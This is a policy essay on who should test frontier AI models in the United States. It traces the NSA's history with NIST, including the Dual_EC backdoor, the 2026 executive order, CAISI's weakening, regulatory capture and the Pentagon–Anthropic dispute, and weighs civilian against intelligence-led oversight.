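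The directives had a practical rationale, since the NSA had far more computer security specialists than any civilian agency and Soviet spies could learn a good deal from unclassified files. But the files included tax, health and benefit records, and many members of Congress did not want a military intelligence agency deciding who could see unclassified information.

The Computer Security Act of 1987, which Congressman Jack Brooks championed, gave the job of securing civilian systems to the agency now called NIST. The NSA could offer NIST technical help but no longer had authority over those systems.

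In March 1989, NIST and the NSA made this division less clear by signing a memorandum that created a technical working group with three members from each agency. The group would review NIST's security techniques before the public saw them, and either agency could take a dispute to the commerce and defence secretaries. EPIC regards the memorandum as an attempt to transfer NIST's authority back to the NSA, which is a slight overstatement because NIST still issued the standards. But Congress's auditors also worried that the NSA had become more than an adviser, because it could now delay a standard it disliked. According to EPIC, the working group went on to develop the Clipper chip.

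### A random number generator with a hidden weakness

Encryption depends on random numbers, because an attacker who can predict a key does not need to break the cipher. In 2006 NIST approved four methods for generating random numbers. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA and was much slower than the others.

Dual_EC uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, where mathematicians have defined a way of adding points together. Adding P to itself *s* times gives another point, *s*P. A computer can easily find *s*P from *s*, but in practice it can't work backwards to find *s*. The generator holds a secret number *s* and repeats two steps:

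1. It computes *s*Q and releases most of that point's horizontal coordinate as its random output.
2. It computes *s*P and uses that point's horizontal coordinate as the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q. After seeing an output, that person can try the roughly 65,000 possible values of the missing part, which gives a short list of candidates for *s*Q. Multiplying the right candidate by *d* gives *d*(*s*Q) = *s*(*d*Q) = *s*P, which reveals the next secret number and therefore all later outputs. They can find the right candidate by checking which one correctly predicts the next output.

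Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed this out in 2007. They did not claim that anyone knew *d*, and NIST kept the standard. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the NSA had deliberately put a weakness into a 2006 standard. NIST then told people to stop using Dual_EC and later withdrew it. Reuters reported that the security company RSA had taken $10 million from the NSA to make Dual_EC the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening the product.

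The NSA has never confirmed that it knew *d*. But a break-in at Juniper, a maker of network equipment, showed how outsiders can take over a weakness of this kind. Juniper used Dual_EC in some of its firewalls with its own choice of Q. In 2012 intruders replaced that Q in Juniper's source code with a different one, which could have let them read customers' private traffic. Juniper announced the discovery only in December 2015.

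### What NIST's advisers found

The NSA had also given good advice on cryptography. In the 1970s it helped protect DES, the federal encryption standard, against an attack that academics did not discover until about 1990. But it also persuaded the designers to accept a shorter key, which made DES easier to break by brute force. Anyone with less expertise than the NSA would have struggled to tell which advice to take.

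NIST asked its outside advisers, the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, to examine how it came to endorse Dual_EC. The committee consulted seven experts, including the cryptographer Ronald Rivest and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. In a July 2014 report, it concluded that NIST had too few cryptographers of its own and depended too heavily on the NSA's.

The committee thought NIST could still ask the NSA for advice, but had to be able to assess it and reject it when necessary. It recommended hiring more cryptographers, working more openly with outside experts and reviewing NIST's legal duty to consult the NSA. It said NIST should seek changes to that duty if it interfered with independent standards.

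NIST's later work suggests that such an arrangement is possible. It chose its post-quantum encryption standards, published in 2024, through an open international competition in which cryptographers could attack each other's proposals for years. The NSA gave advice, but outsiders could check the results.

### What Executive Order 14409 does

With frontier AI, the NSA has the leading role and NIST advises. The White House order of 2 June 2026 directs the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. They must also set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models cross it.

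Before deciding, the director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The list does not include NIST, which the lead agencies need to consult only when they design the tests and the rules for early access.

Developers choose whether to give the government access to their models. A developer can ask whether its model is covered, let the government examine it for up to 30 days before its release to "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. The public may have to wait longer. The order also bars reading this section of the order as authority for compulsory licensing or approval of new models.

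The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how the government uses and protects the models it borrows, but leaves the details for later. It therefore does not settle whether the NSA could use a borrowed model against a foreign network. It also does not mention the equities process, although it has the NSA help run the clearinghouse for software flaws that opened in July. The clearinghouse exists to get flaws fixed, but the NSA may learn about many of them before the software's makers have fixed them.

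Three days after the order, the president signed a memorandum directing security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This made the NSA's position more awkward, because it would be judging products that it had also been instructed to use.

### Commerce against the security officials

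CAISI already had staff and agreements for this work. On 5 May it announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A few days later the announcement disappeared from the web. Gold's *‘It feels like early COVID’* traces the deletion to the White House, which said the announcement would conflict with the coming order. Officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings.

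The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* identifies three factions. Commerce officials had built up civilian testing, security officials wanted intelligence agencies to evaluate models, and pro-industry aides thought any regulation could slow American companies. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (Uren, 2026) reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, proposed a testing centre under the Director of National Intelligence. The pro-industry aides also got something they wanted, as the final order allowed the government 30 days with a model instead of the 90 in an earlier draft. Trump had cancelled the signing of that draft a few hours beforehand.

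The week after the order was signed, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government implemented it. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises the report, CAISI was expected to continue testing internally. CAISI and UK AISI did publish a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, on 23 July. But Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI's latest reports on Chinese models reportedly left out propaganda and censorship. The administration's own AI plan had directed CAISI to study both.

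Some Republicans also objected to the halt. In a letter included in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the senator praised the NSA's expertise but asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible. He argued that open findings help American companies improve their own models and avoid unsafe Chinese ones.

Officials finished the early-access framework at the start of August but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Semafor reported that the White House had discussed it with OpenAI and Anthropic and did not plan to publish it. The framework was still secret in mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models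 with foreign governments. The second question already had practical importance because British testers had lost access to new American models for 17 days the month before.

At a conference on 27 August, NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* notes that "access" could mean using a company's online service, running a model on government computers or using one to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba did not say whether any developer had lent the NSA an unreleased model. The White House had told developers that the testing programme would leave out open-weight models. Anyone can download these, so they are among the hardest to withdraw if testers find a problem later.

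CAISI has since lost more of its independence. The White House removed one director in April after four days, and his successor resigned in July. NIST's director is filling in. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) reported that officials had asked the unit to answer informally to a White House office. Critics fear this will let politicians soften its findings. Others think it could bring the unit more attention and money.

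The companies have meanwhile accepted some outside checks. On 3 December six of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, met the president's AI task force and agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. Auditors could do some of CAISI's and the NSA's routine work, but an auditor without security clearance can't compare a model with classified attack methods.

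### The case for the NSA

People who have broken into well-defended networks can better judge whether a model could do the same. The NSA knows which foreign hackers are active, which of their methods work and which defences they have already beaten. It can test a model against unpublished attacks. It also has staff with security clearances and long experience of guarding secrets, which matters when foreign spies want to steal the model under test. CAISI has roughly 30 employees, according to Gold.

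There are also good reasons to keep some tests secret. A developer that has seen a test can train a model to pass it, so Scale kept its chemistry questions private. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, strongly criticises the NSA's role but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect.

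An agency that both tests models and defends networks can also act faster. If a model finds a way into the electricity grid, the agency can begin warning operators without first negotiating access to another agency's classified files. Semafor's article argues that, since nobody can yet certify a model as safe, the main value of early access is the head start it gives the government on offence and defence.

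But civilians can do more of this work than the argument suggests. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared one week after the model's release. The testers had Kimi K3 attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In a separate set of 41 tasks, it never became able to run arbitrary code on the target, which the best models managed about 20 times. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

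The two institutes published their methods and warned that the simulated network had no active defenders, so readers can judge how much the result means. The NSA could probably have added a comparison with real foreign hackers, but it could have supplied that as advice.

### The case against the NSA

Hickok points out that the order does not require an unclassified report to Congress or give the government's auditors a role. Developers may learn how their own models scored only where officials consider it appropriate. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts the need for security reviews but shows that they can be less secretive. For decades, officials have published the encryption strength or computer performance that triggers an export review while keeping their assessment methods classified. A government could similarly describe the hacking abilities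 it worries about without releasing the test.

Developers also have no clear way to appeal. A company can refuse to lend its model, but as Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute says in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*, "You can't decline the label." The order gives companies no rights they can enforce in court. De Mooy wants the government to give written reasons, let companies appeal to another authority, and allow release by default when the time runs out. These safeguards matter even in a voluntary scheme because, as she suggests, developers have probably calculated that resisting the government would be worse for them than complying.

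The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes using federally funded research centres as assessors, because they have secure buildings and do not depend on AI developers for money. This would help, but the government would need to choose the centres carefully, because one of those the paper suggests, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, works for the NSA.

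The NSA's interest in offence is harder to deal with. *The New York Times* reported in August that the agency was experimenting with Anthropic's Mythos to test American military defences and see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. Such work is normal for a signals intelligence agency, but a tester that hopes to use a model's hacking skills has less reason to ask the developer to weaken them, and may be slow to disclose a flaw the model has found. No public evidence shows that the NSA has distorted an AI test in this way. After Dual_EC, though, companies and foreign governments have reason to want more than the agency's assurance that it hasn't.

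The tests also measure only cyber ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but excellent at designing pathogens would never meet the threshold for a covered frontier model. Uren argues that intelligence agencies should contribute expertise but not be in charge of model assessment, since the NSA does not specialise in biology or chemistry. CAISI does at least have partners in this area, such as Scale, with which it worked on a chemistry benchmark. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach* announced a letter in which a Democratic and a Republican senator urged the task force to take a comprehensive approach to AI safety as well as cyber threats.

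### Britain's defenders inside a spy agency

Britain is the hardest counterexample for anyone who thinks defenders must work apart from spies. Its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which opened in 2016, belongs to GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency. It publishes practical advice, helps companies and hospitals recover from attacks, and has a good reputation with industry. In 2019 it told Microsoft about BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that could have spread between computers as WannaCry did. (The NSA reported another serious Windows flaw to Microsoft the following January.)

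Because the NCSC is part of GCHQ, its staff can see secret intelligence and quickly turn it into a public warning. GCHQ also gives its defensive staff strong influence over equities decisions, which determine whether to disclose a software vulnerability or keep it secret for intelligence use. Under the process it published in 2018, GCHQ starts from a preference for disclosure, and the NCSC's chief executive chairs the committee that oversees the decisions. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, reviews how the process works.

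A body with close ties to an intelligence agency can even publish awkward test results. From 2010 a centre in Banbury examined the equipment that Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, supplied to British networks. Huawei paid for the centre, but its staff had British security clearance, and a board led by the NCSC's chief executive later published annual reports. In 2019 the board described serious faults in Huawei's engineering and said it could give only limited assurance that Britain could manage the risks in the long term.

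The NCSC's independence still has limits. After the Home Office's secret order to Apple in January 2025, advice recommending that lawyers use Apple's encrypted backups disappeared from the NCSC's website, and the government did not explain the change. Lawyers could no longer rely on the NCSC to recommend the safest way to store clients' files.

In Britain, a civilian body, UK AISI, rather than the NCSC, leads the testing of frontier models, though the two cooperate. They also have ties through staff. Transformer reported that a former chief AI officer at GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The NCSC has less power over companies than the June order gives the NSA's director, because it mostly gives advice, which companies can question or ignore.

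Other governments have separated cyber defence from spying. Germany moved its computer security office out of its foreign intelligence service in 1991, and the French cyber agency answers to the prime minister's office. After Snowden's disclosures, an expert group appointed by President Obama recommended making the NSA's defensive arm a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its defenders with its signals intelligence staff in 2016, then created a new cybersecurity directorate in 2019. All these countries have suffered serious attacks, and nobody has shown that either arrangement protects a country better.

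### Three ways to divide the work

Proposals in Washington mostly fall into three groups.

| | Civilian lead with intelligence advice | Joint lead | Intelligence lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges the model | CAISI | CAISI and the NSA | The NSA |
| American example | Bill to put CAISI into law | Incident guidance of October 2026 | NSA designation under the June order |
| What the public can learn | Most results, with secret details removed | Whatever both agencies agree to release | Little, unless a law requires more |
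| Main weakness | Civilians may rely on advice they can't check | One partner can delay the other | The tester may want to use the model |

A civilian lead would need an act of Congress to be secure, since the White House has been able to silence CAISI and remove its director. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved a bill in June that would write CAISI into law. According to Transformer, the bill would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and order a study on moving it out of NIST. That would still be only about a quarter of the British institute's budget, and the Dual_EC episode suggests that a civilian agency with too few experts can follow the NSA's lead even when it has formal control.

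A joint lead seems to work when disagreements have few consequences. CAISI developed the October guidance with the NSA and CISA, drawing on its own experience testing frontier models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Developers are free to ignore the guidance. A joint decision to delay a valuable model would be much more contentious, and if both agencies had to agree before releasing a finding, the NSA could delay publication, as it could under the 1989 memorandum.

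The most developed proposal for putting an intelligence agency in charge of testing is the American AI Security Act, which Congressmen Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced on 10 November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the Commerce Department would write the rules, but developers would have to give the NSA their models and details of their training and safety tests. The NSA would have 30 days to evaluate a model, extendable by another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing the model, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

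The bill deals with several objections to the June order. Congress would have to vote for the powers openly, the review would have a time limit, and it would cover chemical, biological and radiological weapons as well as hacking. But the bill would put the NSA, a signals intelligence agency, in charge of recommendations about biology, and the NSA would still have a strong interest in the models it was judging.

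Having a civilian agency lead, with advice from intelligence agencies, looks like the best of the three options, provided Congress funds enough experts. The NSA would run the classified cyber tests and give CAISI staff with security clearances enough evidence to challenge the NSA's conclusions. CAISI would combine those results with tests for other dangers and publish what it safely could. In an emergency, the NSA could warn network operators directly without waiting for a CAISI report.

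The NSA's testers would also need to be kept separate from the colleagues who break into foreign networks. If a model found a flaw in somebody else's software during a test, the testers would normally have to tell the maker. The NSA would lose some intelligence under this rule, because it could no longer use a flaw to get into a foreign ministry's computers once Microsoft had repaired it. But several companies now have models that can find such flaws, so a rival is more likely to discover the same one soon. Keeping it secret is therefore less worthwhile than it was when the White House wrote the equities charter in 2017.

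## Capture: how to recognise it and what the record shows

Putting a civilian agency in charge of testing AI models would not guarantee its independence. Over the years, its staff might come to serve the NSA, or the companies whose models they test, even if the law stayed the same. A public body is captured when another party's efforts steadily divert it from its purpose towards that party's interests. Critics often allege capture, usually without proving it.

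### A three-part test

Scholars have for decades quoted an 1892 letter as evidence that companies capture the agencies that regulate them, but *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) points out that the letter is only a forecast by a lawyer with a stake in the matter. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, wrote it to advise a railway president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the federal railway commission. Olney expected the commission to see things more the railways' way as it got older, but the letter does not show that it did.

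They set a higher standard. Anyone who alleges capture should:

1. say what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for someone else to dispute;
2. show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the beneficiary's;
3. show that the beneficiary tried to cause the move, and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it.

The fact that a company benefits from a rule does not by itself prove capture. Car safety rules benefit companies that make crash-test dummies, but that is no reason to think those companies wrote the rules. Carpenter and Moss accept that their third requirement will miss some real cases because intent is hard to prove, but they think false accusations are the more common mistake. Their best American example is the board that once controlled which airlines could fly, but they doubt that anyone has fully met the third requirement even in that case.

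They also treat capture as a matter of degree. An agency can lean towards an industry and still do more good than harm, in which case repairing it makes more sense than abolishing it.

### Four reasons for the same silence

Suppose CAISI finds that a new model gives dangerous help with pathogens but publishes nothing. The director may have kept quiet because an official threatened to fire anyone who published, which would be coercion. The president may have lawfully ordered the silence, which would be political direction that voters can hold him responsible for. Or the NSA may have shown the testers good evidence that publication would help an attacker, and they checked it and were persuaded.

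The NSA could capture the testers without threatening them or giving an order. After relying on the NSA for years for experts, secure buildings and their next jobs, the testers might no longer think to propose publishing anything it would dislike.

All four look the same from outside because no report appears. To tell them apart, it helps to know how often the agency has rejected the NSA's advice, whether it recorded its reasons, and whether it resumed publishing once the pressure stopped. A coerced official usually returns to the old practice at the first opportunity, while a captured one sees no reason to.

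The boundaries are not always sharp. *Capture by Threat*, a 2003 paper by the economists Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella, treats threats as one way of capturing officials. Repeated coercion can also lead to capture in the narrower sense, because officials who object tend to leave and their replacements know what happened to their predecessors.

### What companies and spy agencies can offer

Material capture works through money, jobs and budgets. Informational capture happens when a public body depends on another party for the facts it needs. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) observes that policymakers who know how little they understand turn to those with expertise, and that the dominant technology companies supplying it have interests of their own. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a different version in 2010, in which companies send a regulator more technical material than it can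 check. Cultural capture can happen without payment or dependence, when officials share a company's outlook because they admire its people, went to the same universities or want to belong to the same circle.

An AI company can offer a tester a much higher salary, and it knows more about its own model than anyone else. An intelligence agency has classified evidence, security clearances and the prestige of secret work.

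Carpenter and Moss wrote mainly about capture by industry, though they allow that other interests can capture a regulator. Their test is harder to apply to the NSA because collecting foreign intelligence is itself in the public interest. It is therefore best to judge each case against the legal purpose of the body the NSA is said to have captured. NIST, for example, approves encryption standards to protect the people who use them. By that measure, the best-supported case of capture is NIST's acceptance of a weakened random number generator from the NSA.

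The other difficulty is secrecy. American lobbyists have to register and report their spending, but a spy agency's advice to a testing body may be classified. A lack of public evidence of capture is therefore less reassuring about a spy agency than about a company.

### How AI companies influence policy

Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen of them named agenda-setting, meaning influence over which problems officials discuss. Thirteen named advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten named academic capture, such as company funding that steers research. Nine named information management, seven named cultural capture through status, and seven named influence over the media.

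The experts mostly worried that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that put too much weight on some goals. The study recommended more technical expertise in government and independent funding for research, which would reduce officials' dependence on the companies.

The numbers are counts of experts who mentioned each channel, and don't measure how often companies use it or whether it works. Experts on AI policy are a small group who read each other's work, so 15 similar answers are not 15 independent observations. The study is a good guide to where to look for capture, but it can't establish that capture led to any particular policy.

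*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, maintains that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors. It warns that many other groups would try to sway such a regulator, including lawyers, doctors and teachers, who may want to protect their jobs from AI. This warning is fair, and it conflicts less with the interviews than it first appears to, because the experts were worried less about rules that protect incumbents than about having too few rules.

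### National security in the companies' submissions

In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) examines how AI companies used security arguments in their replies. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state laws could undermine national security. It proposed a voluntary partnership with the federal government instead. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, partly so the country could focus on protecting national security. Amazon linked national security to open markets. Anthropic supported maintaining American "dominance" and asked the government to remove barriers to deploying AI rapidly.

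Abiri calls the underlying idea the "Regulation Sacrifice", meaning that a country gives up safety oversight to win a race. He thinks it fails even as a security policy because technological leads do not last. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine per cent to two per cent in 13 months.

Knowing whether the argument is right would not show whether it captured anyone, because a company can make a true argument for selfish reasons and an official can honestly accept a false one. Abiri chose striking passages and did not count how often each argument appeared. Some of the passages he quotes are evidence against capture, since Anthropic wanted federal agencies to be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly, which would give the government more capacity to oversee the industry.

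Policy moved in the direction that OpenAI and Google wanted, but the dates make it harder to show that their submissions were the cause. President Trump had already condemned his predecessor's AI safeguards as "onerous" in January 2025, before the companies replied in March. In May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which went further than overriding state laws on frontier models, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

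### Money and jobs

AI companies have spent much more on lobbying since the interviews. According to OpenSecrets, which tracks money in American politics, OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024, and Anthropic's rose from $280,000 to $720,000. The number of organisations lobbying on AI rose from 458 to 648.

Election spending is much larger. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched a political group with more than $100 million to oppose what they regarded as excessive AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger rules. This spending shows that the companies want influence, but they are funding opposing sides, so it is difficult to say what the industry as a whole has gained from it.

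People also move between the companies and the security agencies. Paul Nakasone joined OpenAI's board in 2024, a few months after stepping down as director of the NSA. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives, including senior figures from OpenAI, Meta and Palantir, lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise it.

Three advocacy groups are suing over Project Meridian, a Pentagon panel on future military technology. Its leaders include Elon Musk, whose company develops AI models, and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril. The groups allege that the panel breaks a law requiring open meetings and balanced membership. In November 2026 a judge called its work "entirely opaque" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). MITRE, the non-profit running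 the project, says that taking part brings no advantage in winning contracts. Nobody can tell whether the panel's recommendations favour its members until it makes them.

Research on other agencies suggests that job moves sometimes affect decisions. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. But a 2015 study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, found that those who later left for private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, perhaps to show future employers how good they were.

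An AI tester could respond to either incentive. Finding a dangerous flaw is a good way to impress a laboratory, but publishing it might not be. The developers whose models CAISI tests are also the obvious next employers for its staff, so it would be sensible to make staff wait before joining one. If the wait were too long, though, few good engineers would take the government job.

### A court that almost never refuses

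Between 1979 and 2012 the government made more than 33,900 surveillance applications to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which refused 11. This approval rate of 99.97 per cent is the most familiar statistic about capture by the security agencies, and critics often cite it as evidence that the court is a rubber stamp.

Ordinary judges refuse criminal wiretap applications just as rarely. Reggie Walton, then the surveillance court's presiding judge, told the Senate in 2013 that they had refused only five of 13,593 between 2008 and 2012. Few people think the police have captured these judges, so a low refusal rate alone is weak evidence of capture.

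The rate is misleading partly because it counts only final decisions. The government usually sends the surveillance court a draft first. The court's lawyers look for problems, and the government can then rewrite the application or withdraw it. Over three months in 2013, the court found that 24.4 per cent of the matters before it involved substantive changes. Later official figures include such changes. In 2017 the court modified 391 of 1,614 applications, refused 50 in part and refused 26 outright, or 29 per cent in total.

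These figures don't prove that the court is independent either, because judges can edit a quarter of the applications and still be misled by the rest. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four, and the department later conceded that at least two lacked a sufficient basis.

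The court's approval of bulk telephone records collection in 2006 is better evidence than any percentage. It clearly shifted the law in the NSA's favour, but the judges had heard only the government's side and may simply have been persuaded. In 2015 Congress created a panel of outside lawyers who can argue against the government in important cases. This is a good remedy for missing information, but it would do little if the judges no longer wanted to hear objections.

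### Removing the watchdogs

Walton later ruled in a case about the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which had criticised the telephone programme. In January 2025 the White House removed the Board's three Democratic members, leaving only one member on a Board that needs three to do formal business. Two of those removed, Edward Felten and Travis LeBlanc, sued.

The dispute was over whether the law let the president remove Board members at will. The Board's original statute, from 2004, said that members served at the president's pleasure. In 2007 Congress rebuilt the Board as an independent agency and dropped those words, but it did not say when a president could remove a member. In May 2025 Walton ruled that the removals were unlawful, because a board that reviews the executive's surveillance can't do its job if the president can dismiss its members at will. An appeals court suspended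 his ruling in July while it considered the government's appeal.

The removals weakened oversight of the intelligence agencies, which therefore stood to benefit, but there is no public evidence that the agencies asked for them. Trump also seems unlikely to have been acting on the agencies' behalf. He had quarrelled with them over Carter Page, and in April 2024 he had urged Congress to "KILL FISA", the law under which they conduct much of their surveillance. The removals are better described as political direction than as capture by the agencies, and the courts had to decide whether they were lawful.

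### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Coercion is easier to recognise in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" of its model, Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that existing law did not account for the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough to fight without human control. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means to stop uses that broke the limits.

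On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label it a "supply chain risk", or might use a wartime production law to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

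Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon then issued formal designations under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the president's directive and the first designation on 26 March. Her *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) still allowed the Pentagon to switch suppliers by lawful means. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Anthropic, had called the company "hostile" in a memo dated 2 March. Two days later, he emailed its chief executive that they were "very close"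 to agreeing on a contract. Lin thought this hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The government had also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude once it was running on military systems.

The case in Washington went the other way. In April the appeals court refused to suspend the second designation, and on 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law in that case is broader, as The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains. It covers a supplier that might "manipulate" a product, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the motive. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, objecting that the government could now designate any contractor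 whose lawful restrictions it disliked.

The majority had "no quarrel" with the California court's view of Anthropic's motives, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The two courts disagreed, however, about retaliation. For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their military work, but the ruling does not bar Claude from the rest of government. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Based on three earlier cases, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

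### Who should set the limits?

The government's main argument is democratic accountability, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported in April. If each supplier sets its own limits, soldiers may also find mid-operation that a tool won't perform a lawful task. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time whenever it wanted an exception. According to WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman said the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement.

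This is a strong argument against letting companies decide how a country fights, but a weaker defence of "all lawful uses", because the government's own lawyers often decide what is lawful, sometimes in secret, as they did with the telephone records. Elected officials could answer Anthropic's concern by passing a law that explicitly bans AI-assisted mass surveillance, which would make the company's contract matter much less.

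The argument is also a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from someone else, which Anthropic offered to help it do, but not for making a contractor cut commercial ties unrelated to the military. Hegseth had set a deadline and threatened harm far beyond the loss of a contract, which is coercion in the ordinary sense. The September ruling does not change that, because a lawful threat can still be coercive.

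OpenAI and, reportedly, xAI accepted the Pentagon's wording, which allowed "all lawful purposes". OpenAI announced its agreement within hours of the ban on Anthropic, and said it still ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. These limits largely followed existing law and Pentagon policy. After criticism, OpenAI added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whose company had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, told his staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater".

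None of this shows that the Pentagon captured a public body, because Anthropic is a private company and did not give way. The greater danger is to the public bodies that watched. Michael, who wrote the memo calling Anthropic hostile, is now designing the system through which AI companies must report safety incidents to the government. A civilian tester who criticises a model the Pentagon wants may remember what happened to Anthropic. Coercion will have turned into capture if testers soften their findings for that reason and keep doing so when nobody is threatening them.

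### How strong is the evidence?

A strong grade in the table requires good public evidence for all three parts of the test. A partial grade means a public body's conduct moved in the beneficiary's favour, but political direction, coercion or honest agreement could explain it. A weak grade means nobody has shown such a move, or nobody has shown the beneficiary's part in it. The grades describe only the evidence of capture, so a harmful decision can still receive a weak grade.

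| Case | Possible beneficiary | Evidence of capture | Missing link |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's approval of Dual_EC | NSA | Strong | The NSA has never confirmed that it knew the secret number |
| NIST's role as a Clipper keyholder | Police and NSA | Partial | The White House set the policy openly, so NIST may only have followed political direction |
| Surveillance court's approval of bulk telephone records | NSA | Partial | Nothing shows that the judges were captured and not simply persuaded in a one-sided hearing |
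| Surveillance court's approval rate | Intelligence agencies | Weak | Nobody knows how many applications a fully independent court would have refused |
| Oversight Board removals | Intelligence agencies | Weak | No public evidence shows that the agencies sought them |
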